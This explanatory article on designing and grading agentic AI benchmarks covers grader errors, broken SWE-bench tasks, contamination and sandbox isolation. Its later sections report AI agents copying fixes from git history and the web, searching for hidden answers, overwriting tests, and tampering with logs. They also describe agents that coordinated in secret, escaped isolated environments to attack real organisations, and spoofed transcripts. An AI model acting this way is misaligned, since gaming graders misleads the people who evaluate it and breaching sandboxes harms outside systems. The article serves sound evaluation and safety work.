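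Suppose the gold query returns A, B, C and the agent's query returns A, C, B, D. The lists share three of the four distinct records, so the first factor is 3/4. Of the three pairs these shared records form, A–B and A–C are in the right order and B–C is not, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 and the second factor is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The reward is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5.

If the gold answer is A, B, C and the agent returns C, B, A, its reward is 0, the same as for an error message, even though it found every record and nothing else. That is reasonable if the user asked for a sorted list. But a database may return rows in any order when the query does not specify one, so the grader can fail a correct answer when the user didn't ask for a particular order. Column order also matters, so the record ("Ross", 29) earns no credit if the gold record is (29, "Ross").

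An incorrect query can pass because the grader checks results on only one database. If the task is to find students over 20 and the agent writes a query for students aged 20 or more, the query still returns the correct records whenever no student in the table is exactly 20.

### Running hidden tests

Two correct programs can look entirely different, so graders usually run code against tests that the agent has not seen. Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug that a Python project's developers fixed, and the grader reuses the tests from that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests, and the agent must pass every test in both. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. The second set, the regression tests, passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards,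 to confirm that the agent has not broken anything else.

The original developers wrote these tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for a different one. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails with an import error. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

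Tests can also be too easy to pass. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the grader compares their results with those of a correct program on random inputs. The grader varied the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory. A program that worked for only one shape could therefore pass, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Poorly chosen numbers also let incorrect programs pass. The function relu returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so if all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes.

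### Asking a model to judge

Some work, such as a written report, has no single correct form and can't be executed. Evaluators often grade it by giving a language model the result and a list of criteria. This model judge can accept unanticipated wording, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and its errors stay hidden until someone compares its verdicts with human ones. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, includes some questions with no answer, and its judge accepted empty replies to them as correct. A model judge also reads whatever the agent wrote, including any text meant to influence its verdict.

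Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, and elsewhere using model judges calibrated against experts. It suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing the answer "Unknown", to avoid made-up verdicts when a judge lacks enough information. It also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because a grader that requires certain tool calls in a certain order fails agents that found another way.

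Human labels are imperfect too. Shi and colleagues asked two people to label why 200 attempts had failed, choosing among 12 reasons. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.51 against the reference labels. Agreement among people and models is probably higher on pass-or-fail verdicts, because choosing among 12 reasons is harder.

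### Checks before release

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on known faults in benchmarks. It distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. The checklist has ten items on the task and its environment, a set of items for each type of grader, and thirteen on what developers should report.

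Task authors can catch many of the faults by running a few artificial agents. The reference solution must pass, as Harbor and InterCode already require.

A grader must not give credit to an agent that does nothing, but τ-bench's grader did. Its developers deliberately included requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the grader counted these tasks as successes if the database stayed as it was. They made up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, and that score alone does not show whether it carried out any customer's request. Including such requests is sensible because an airline wants an agent that refuses them, but grading them properly would require evidence of a refusal, such as an explanation that cites the right rule.

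The tests must accept correct solutions that differ from the reference. The most direct way to get such a solution is to have someone solve the task from the instruction alone. In the pylint task, that person would probably have chosen a name other than `get_annotation`, which would have exposed the fault.

Task authors should also run the test script on plausible wrong solutions. The script for the file task in the previous section has a gap that the other runs could easily miss. Suppose an agent leaves a scratch file in /archive and lists only the three log files. The script passes this list, even though the instruction asked for the names of the files in /archive. An agent that leaves the same scratch file and correctly lists all four names fails. The author could fix this by comparing the list with the contents of /archive and deciding separately whether extra files are acceptable.

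Attempts by real agents can also reveal broken tasks. If a frontier model fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic considers the task probably broken. Some faults are harder to spot because they affect only certain models, and these faults can change a ranking. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models that stopped at the stated score failed, and models that ignored the target did better.

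Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven lacked task validity, seven lacked outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion. Each item on the checklist is worth one point, so the totals are a poor guide to how much a flaw matters. WebArena's errors inflated scores by at most 5.2%, whereas on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests.

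### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Human review before release does not guarantee sound tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI organized a review in which three engineers checked each task for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI published a new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

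SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public, from a wider range of projects. It too uses tests from real code changes. Its developers had people add missing details to the task descriptions and check that the tests left room for different solutions.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an independent auditor who had checked 100 random tasks posted the results as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task required letting users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another, from the flipt software project, the original developers made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and wrote tests that matched the mistake. They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail. The reference solution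 passes because it contains the same error.

The auditor also objected to the added details, which often described the reference solution far beyond what the tests checked. This makes a task fairer but leaves the agent fewer decisions to make.

OpenAI's own audit followed in July, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to each task's code ran the tests and investigated failed attempts several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, studying the description, tests and reference solution before the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

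The audit distinguishes four flaws:

- Overly strict tests demand details of implementation that the description does not specify.
- Underspecified descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

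The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes nearly everything produces few of those. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. In the earlier audit, which avoided this bias by using a random sample, lenient tests were among the most common problems.

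OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. It named no replacement but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Datacurve, a company that had already made such a benchmark, had reviewed SWE-Bench Pro's verdicts and judged about a third of them wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve had an interest in that result, and it counted attempts whereas OpenAI counted tasks, so the similar figures do not confirm each other.

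### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

A benchmark developer who wants hard tasks will naturally pick the ones that agents fail, but these include every impossible task. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, and agents fail another 100 because they are hard. Impossible tasks then make up 5% of the whole collection but a third of the 150 tasks that agents fail.

To build Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks, Shi and colleagues began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. A model then scored each task on whether its tests matched its instruction and whether its difficulty was genuine, which left 307. Fourteen human reviewers checked those and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The share among all 1,311 may have been higher, because the reviewers saw only tasks that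 had passed the model's audit. A senior panel chose 100 of the remaining tasks, and further repairs and removals left 82.

Some of the rejected tasks had the same flaws that OpenAI later described. A SWE-Bench Pro task checked for exact log messages and internal labels that were not in the instruction. CRustBench, in which agents translate C programs into Rust, required the translation to fit one handwritten interface, so correct translations with a different structure failed.

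The same selection effect explains part of the 59.4% share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because that figure covers only the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly completes a share *s* of the tasks. If the grader fails a share *f* of correct attempts and passes a share *g* of incorrect ones, the expected pass rate is

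*p* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*g*

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of completed tasks (*f*) and accepts 20% of uncompleted ones (*g*). An agent that completes nothing then scores 20%, and a perfect agent scores 90%. An agent that completes 60% of tasks scores 62%, which looks accurate only because the two errors almost cancel. An agent that completes 80% scores 76%, so the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14. The grader multiplies every difference between agents by 1 − *f* − *g*, which is 0.7 here. Graders that make both kinds of error therefore make agents look more alike than they are, even when the errors favor no agent.

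Broken tasks lower the maximum score an agent can reach. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, that maximum would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so even a much better model could have gained at most 2.7 points.

In SWE-Bench Pro, the ceiling should be lower still. The engineers classed 249 tasks as broken, which leaves 482, or 65.9%. But the best models had already reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so they must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests, which make a task easier to pass, account for some of these. The engineers gave them as the main flaw in about 69 tasks. A model that passed all of those and every sound task would have about 551 passes, leaving about 36 unexplained. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly, or the model may have guessed what the tests checked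 for or found the answer somewhere. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to read the trajectories.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much lenient tests raise scores by having project maintainers, who decide in practice whether code is good enough, review patches (proposed code changes). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches from five models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% approval became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the approval rates were 35 points below the automated test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

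False passes account for only part of this difference. Maintainers rejected some patches that the tests should have failed, because they did not fix the fault or because they broke other code. They rejected others for poor style, which the tests were not designed to measure. An earlier study that Zhu and colleagues cite looked only for incorrect patches and found them passing on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents also had only one attempt, while human developers normally get comments and revise their work. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the maintainers' complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

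METR also looked for false failures and found few. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a rejected patch in only one task. OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the tasks it audited, but its engineers were checking whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and they looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. METR counted only correct solutions that an agent had actually written and the tests had rejected. When most failed patches are wrong, even an unfair test has few correct ones to reject. METR's sample was also small, and with one case in 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

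## Keeping the answers out of the agent's reach

Hidden tests can show that a fix works, but not whether the agent devised or copied it. Copying is especially effective on SWE-bench and its successors because the developers' own fix passes every test they wrote for it, including the unfair ones.

### Three routes to an answer

A model trained on web pages or code that include a benchmark's tasks or solutions may reproduce a solution from memory. This problem is called contamination, and changing the environment cannot undo it.

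An answer may also be left in the environment. A SWE-bench task uses a copy of a public code repository, set back to the commit (saved version) just before the developers fixed the bug. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that resetting a repository only moves a pointer in Git, the program that stores these versions. The later commits stay on disk until a cleanup removes them, and the default cleanup keeps recent ones. An agent that lists the full history may therefore find the fix in its own working folder. Answers can be left in other files too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file.

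Finally, the agent may find the answer on the live web. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's o3 downloaded the current version of a function it was supposed to repair. CAISI calls finding answers during a test "solution contamination", which can affect even tasks written after the model's release.

A public benchmark built from public code is exposed in all three ways. *AgentSeal*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro posted on a forum, found about 75% of the reference fixes in the projects' public main branches. For 148 of the 731 tasks, the hidden tests were visible in the original code change. Model developers train on public code, though public availability does not prove that any of them trained on this material. Popular benchmarks also attract mirror sites and published solutions.

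The risk grows when developers train models in the same format as the test. Training tasks may come from the same repositories as the test tasks. If a training environment leaks its answers, a model earns rewards for finding them, so it may learn to look for them in other environments.

### Cursor's study of SWE-Bench Pro

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a June 2026 study by Cursor in which an AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor received the task and the trajectory but not the grade. It concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all trajectories and took it from the repository's later history in 9%. Cursor sells a coding agent and has its own model, Composer 2.5, so it has a commercial interest in how people read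 coding scores.

Cursor then closed both routes. It replaced the history with a single commit, restored the original only for grading, and blocked the network except for a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure corresponds to about 400 tasks, but Opus 4.8 solved only about 103 fewer after the routes were closed. The agent could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those 400 tasks without the answer, and may have copied it because that was quicker.

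Copied fixes could also explain how models passed more than the roughly 551 tasks that OpenAI's audit left passable. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 with the routes open and 534 with them closed.

Cursor's conclusion favors private benchmarks, and Cursor has a possible conflict of interest because it has its own, CursorBench. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, a result the company would have little reason to invent.

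Other groups have confirmed the basic finding. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Scale AI, which made the benchmark, report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and that it still solved 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked. That share is close to the three quarters implied by Cursor's figures. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance variation between runs would have produced numbers closer to equal.

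Two groups measured the effect of repository history alone. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that it inflated SWE-Bench Pro scores by up to 6.9%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) traced a leak in SWE-bench Multilingual to image-building code that removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Removing those commits as well did not raise the score of any of the eight models tested.

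| Source | Benchmark | Routes closed | Model | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | history and web | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | history and web | Opus 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | history and web | Opus 4.6 | under 1 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | history and web | Opus 4.8 | 9.1 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | history and web | Opus 4.7 | 4.3 |
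| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | history | Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | history | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |

Opus 4.7's score fell more in the study that closed only the history than in the one that closed both routes, so the drop can't be a fixed property of the model. Harnesses and prompts differ, and Cursor saw more attempts to find the answer when it told the model to keep working without stopping. The amount of copying also predicts the drop poorly. Datacurve's audit, reported by VentureBeat, found that Opus 4.6 had copied the fix from the history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts reviewed, but Cursor measured a drop of less than one point for that model.

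### Searching when there is nothing to find

Blocking access to the answers stops agents from copying them, but agents may still search for them. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, in containers with no network access and no later commits. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. On one Linux task, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at an earlier commit and that the fix might still be in the copy. It looked for orphaned commits, tried to reach the kernel's website, searched the disk for another copy of the source code, and then went back to the task.

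Gui argues that models learn this habit in leaky training environments. All the models used the same harness, so the differences between them probably come from training, but the study did not observe any training. Some of the flagged commands are also ambiguous, since a programmer might list installed packages for ordinary reasons.

Opus 4.8 copied often in Cursor's study but made no clear attempt to do so in Gui's. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's results make that hard to accept in general, because the two studies used different tasks, prompts and permissions.

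### The contamination of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination as well as flawed tests. It first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, had hidden tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

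OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5 knew the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much in cases of strong contamination. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a comment from the changed code, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the description.

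This is good evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks or the code behind them. It does not show how many points they gained, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected. Not all such knowledge is improper, since a good Django programmer also knows what changed in version 4.1. A stronger test checks whether a model has memorized benchmark material better than other code from the same repositories. According to the conference site AI Engineer, the data company Surge AI made this comparison and reported contamination in a Claude model.

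When OpenAI applied its method to SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix. Newer models may remember more. On the repaired benchmark, with the network closed and the fixes removed from the history, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. Dan and colleagues point out that the fixes are older than the models and that these precautions do not stop memorization. It is therefore unclear how much of that performance was recall.

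### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to restrict the agent's access to the repository's history. Cursor's single-commit method is thorough, but it also removes the earlier commits, which programmers use to learn why the code was written as it was. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes removing only the history after the original bug report.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the history to a hidden folder in the same container. An agent that searches the whole disk, as some of Gui's agents did, might find it there. The center also warns that the official SWE-Bench Pro images in Harbor's registry may still be unpatched. Groups that report a score should therefore name the exact image they used.

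The next step is to restrict the network. Blocking a list of sites leaves the agent the most freedom, but Epoch AI notes that someone has to keep updating the list as new sites copy the tasks. Allowing only listed sites is safer, though even a package registry can leak an answer. For example, o3 sometimes installed the newest release of the library it was repairing and read the corrected code. Cursor's sealed runs allowed package registries, so the 73.0% result may still include a few copied fixes.

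Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to its model. They also turn off web tools that run on outside servers, because blocking the container does not affect them. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to its model, but the block still stopped it.

A closed network makes results easier to reproduce, but it also cuts the agent off from legitimate help. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages or images that an offline agent can't open. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but it allows package installation and access to selected sites in hacking tests, where agents had made reasonable use of documentation and a public database of factored numbers.

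Neither measure affects what a model has memorized. To rule out memorized answers, evaluators need tasks that the model has not seen. They can keep tasks private, as Cursor does, or continually refresh them with new bug reports, as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do.

Outsiders have difficulty checking private tasks. OpenAI and an independent auditor could expose the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. Tasks also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model means sending them to whoever hosts it. Private code does not help if the agent can open the repository that holds the answer. Superconductor, a software vendor, found 12 runs in which agents had searched its GitHub repository for the accepted fix.

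A lower score on private tasks is weak evidence of contamination. Scale AI reports on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that performance dropped on a private set of commercial code, and interprets this as a sign that models struggle with novel problems. But commercial code may simply be harder.

Anyone can still inspect tasks that are refreshed each month, but this month's pass rate is not comparable with last month's unless someone reruns the older models. An agent can also find a recent fix on the web as easily as an old one, so these tasks still need a closed network.

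Marker strings, often called canary strings, are a protection that takes less work. Benchmark creators put a unique string in every file so that model developers can discard any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends this along with password protection. Neither makes a benchmark much less open, but a marker works only if developers filter for it and people who copy the files leave it in. It also can't protect a fix that was public before the benchmark existed, because the original project's files don't contain the string. Passwords and encryption are limited too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and decoded its answers.

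The last remedy is to review the trajectories. CAISI gives several AI reviewers the intended solution, combines their verdicts and has people check cases of apparent cheating. This can catch routes nobody thought to close, but it can't reliably detect recall, which may leave no trace in the agent's actions. Simple rules take less effort but cause false failures. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* marks a successful run as failed if the agent used `git log` or `git show`, both everyday commands whose use Gui normally counts as legitimate.

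Publishing trajectories lets other people repeat the review. SWE-bench's public records allowed outsiders to work out how the history leak had affected its leaderboard. But public records also put worked solutions online, where they may end up in training data. For evaluators who want to keep some tasks secret, CAISI suggests publishing the records for a representative subset.

### Whether looking it up is cheating

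Programmers look things up all the time. If a library's developers have already fixed a bug, it usually makes sense to use their fix rather than spend time recreating it. An agent that uses an existing fix when no rule forbids it has arguably done its job well. Jain accepts that some evaluations should give agents broad access because using the surrounding context is part of the skill. The UK AI Security Institute found every model it tested trying to cheat in hacking evaluations, but it says the word "cheat" need not imply an intent to deceive, The Decoder reports.

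For measurement purposes, CAISI takes the opposite view and counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, whatever the instructions said. A programmer facing a new bug can't copy a fix that nobody has written yet, so a copied answer is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new bug. Ignoring cheating would also penalize models that keep to the spirit of the task.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because whether the agent behaved badly is a separate question from whether its score is valid. A copied fix makes the score misleading even if the agent did nothing wrong. Criticizing the agent as well is fair only if the evaluator had told it what was off limits.

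CAISI therefore advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others. Its old instructions for one hacking benchmark forbade looking up any further details of the vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. The new version allows the download and forbids looking up analyses or attack code. For a repository task, the rules might read:

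```
You may read the project's history up to the current commit.
You may install packages, but not a newer release of this project.
You may not look for the developers' fix or their tests, whether
online, in later commits or elsewhere on this machine.
If you break these rules, the attempt counts as a failure.
```

*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) tested three open-weight models and found that instructing them to build original solutions sharply reduced shortcuts but barely affected their ability to solve problems. It still recommends isolation, because a model can ignore an instruction. Evaluators also have to enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will score higher.

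A benchmark's documentation should state the network setting and the rules, so that every group runs the same test. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their published trajectories.

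## Isolating the agent from real systems

Closing the network hides answers from the agent and also protects people outside the evaluation. An agent that runs code can delete records, attack servers and submit forms. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing took unauthorized actions against real organizations.

Isolation also has to protect the grader. An agent can set its own score if it can edit the tests, as on SWE-Lancer, or the log that the grader reads.

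Attempts also have to be isolated from one another, because a pass rate is hard to interpret when the attempts are not independent. Suppose 1,200 attempts run at once and each has a 1% chance of discovering a way to cheat. About 12 will cheat if the attempts are separate, but if the agents can leave messages for one another, one discovery can spread to all 1,200.

### Containers and virtual machines

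All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting, such as a folder shared with the host, can therefore expose the host and the other attempts running on it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. To reach the host, an agent that takes complete control of that kernel must still get past the software that runs the virtual machine, which usually has fewer ways to break through.

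Virtual machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly. Their disk images can take up many gigabytes, whereas a container recipe is a short text file that anyone can read and share. A group that wants the stronger isolation of a virtual machine can still use the recipe by running the container inside one. The recipe stays the same, so each group can choose how strongly to isolate a task without creating a new version of it.

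A container is enough for the file task. In a hacking test, the agent has instructions to look for weaknesses, so a virtual machine is a sensible minimum. Other tasks need a virtual machine because the agent works on a full desktop. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) runs every desktop on the same virtual machine setup at one cloud provider so that differences between users' machines don't affect the results, but this makes all users depend on that provider.

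They also put the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments, such as containers or virtual machines), so the agent's program keeps running even if the agent breaks the desktop. Every click and keystroke then has to cross a connection between the two, which can introduce errors. On a leaderboard, a keystroke lost this way would look like a mistake by the model. Aggarwal and colleagues compared the inputs they sent with the inputs an application received, and found several faults in widely used tools.

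Harbor can also isolate the grader from the agent by running the tests in a separate container. The agent then cannot change the tests, though it can still leave misleading files for them to read.

### Network policy

These barriers do not stop an agent from doing harm through an open internet connection. The strictest practical policy lets the environment contact only the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for hacking tests, including those that outside partners run on its unreleased models. The model's access key should also stay outside the environment. A relay can add the key to each request, so an agent searching its container does not find it.

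An allow-list, which permits connections only to named sites, gives the agent access to more resources. But it usually controls which sites the agent contacts, not what it does there. Package registries, for example, accept uploads from programmers as well as supplying them with software. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. Cursor left access to package registries open in its otherwise sealed runs of SWE-Bench Pro. A local, read-only copy of the packages would allow downloads without uploads, but someone has to store and update it.

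Evaluators also have to decide where to enforce the policy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude got around limits built into its web-fetching tool. A limit in a tool blocks only forbidden requests that go through the tool and that its checks detect, while a firewall outside the environment applies to every connection, whichever program makes it.

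A serious argument for leaving the network open in some tests is that human attackers have the internet, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. AISI used to give agents open internet access in its hacking tests for this reason.

### Live services and frozen copies

Open internet access also makes scores harder to reproduce, as Terminal-Bench's developers found with the YouTube task in their first release. Two groups that run such a task a month apart give their agents different tests, even if the container files are identical.

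The obvious way to avoid depending on live websites is to use saved copies. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a framework that runs seven existing benchmarks with one common harness and can replace live web access with pages saved in advance. They point out that when a page disappears or a search returns different results, the model is marked as failing even though it could not have found the evidence. With saved pages, every model gets the same material in the same form.

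The same tasks produced substantially different results online and offline. This comparison does not isolate the effect of a changing web, because the two modes can also differ in which evidence is available and how it is presented. Still, an offline score cannot substitute for an online one, and a benchmark with both modes should report their scores separately.

Saved pages also favor the search strategies that their collector expected. An agent that tries a sensible query nobody anticipated finds nothing, and the grader marks the attempt as a failure. If the agent has to change something, such as a booking, developers must build an imitation of the service, as τ-bench did for an airline and a shop. Real work also involves logins that expire, colleagues who edit the same file and services that go down for an hour. An imitation includes these only if someone programs them, and the programming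 can fail, as it did in the GAIA2 adapter that never triggered its events.

A frozen copy is still the better choice for most coding and office tasks, because a reproducible test of a slightly simplified job is more useful than a realistic test that nobody can repeat. The case for freezing is weaker for web research, where coping with changing sources is part of the skill.

### Isolation that nobody had tested

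On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own hacking evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

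An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environments. The prompts described them as simulations without internet access, but they were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection until the July review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

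Anthropic reported in September that its review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The open connection had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

Someone might have prevented all of this by trying to open an outside web page before the runs began. They would have had to try it from every machine in the exercise, because the open connection was on machines the agent reached along the way as well as those where it started. Instead, Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

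Anthropic's usual practice was to read a sample of transcripts afterwards, which is a poor substitute when the events are so rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six. A 10% sample would have missed all six more often than not.

The false statement in the prompts made the open connection more dangerous. Hacking exercises are full of realistic imitation companies, so a real company does not stand out, and in one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In July, Anthropic thought the models had sincerely believed that real systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that they had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. Under either explanation, the false statement did harm because it supported the wrong conclusion that the systems were simulated.

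Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails and the claim becomes false. Some evidence suggests that such wording helps. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added signs that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In reruns of a different incident, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Clear instructions are therefore worth including, but evaluators can't rely on them to contain an agent.

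### Attempts that were not separate

OpenAI's incident involved a different kind of failure. Its agents were working in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, later examined what the agents had done between July 7 and 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them had been in contact through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, partly by attempting to tamper with logs.

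noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and the number of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face at 700. The motive was at first unclear. According to OpenAI's early account, as The Decoder relayed it, the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

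All three kinds of protection failed here, and the failures were connected. Because the agents could communicate, their attempts were not independent, and any scores from that week measured the group's discoveries as much as each agent's ability. The agents also attacked an outside company to learn about the grader, so the environment needs a barrier even if the grader has one.

The incident also casts doubt on transcripts as evidence. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. To check whether isolation held, an evaluator needs a record that the agent cannot write to, such as a network log on another machine.

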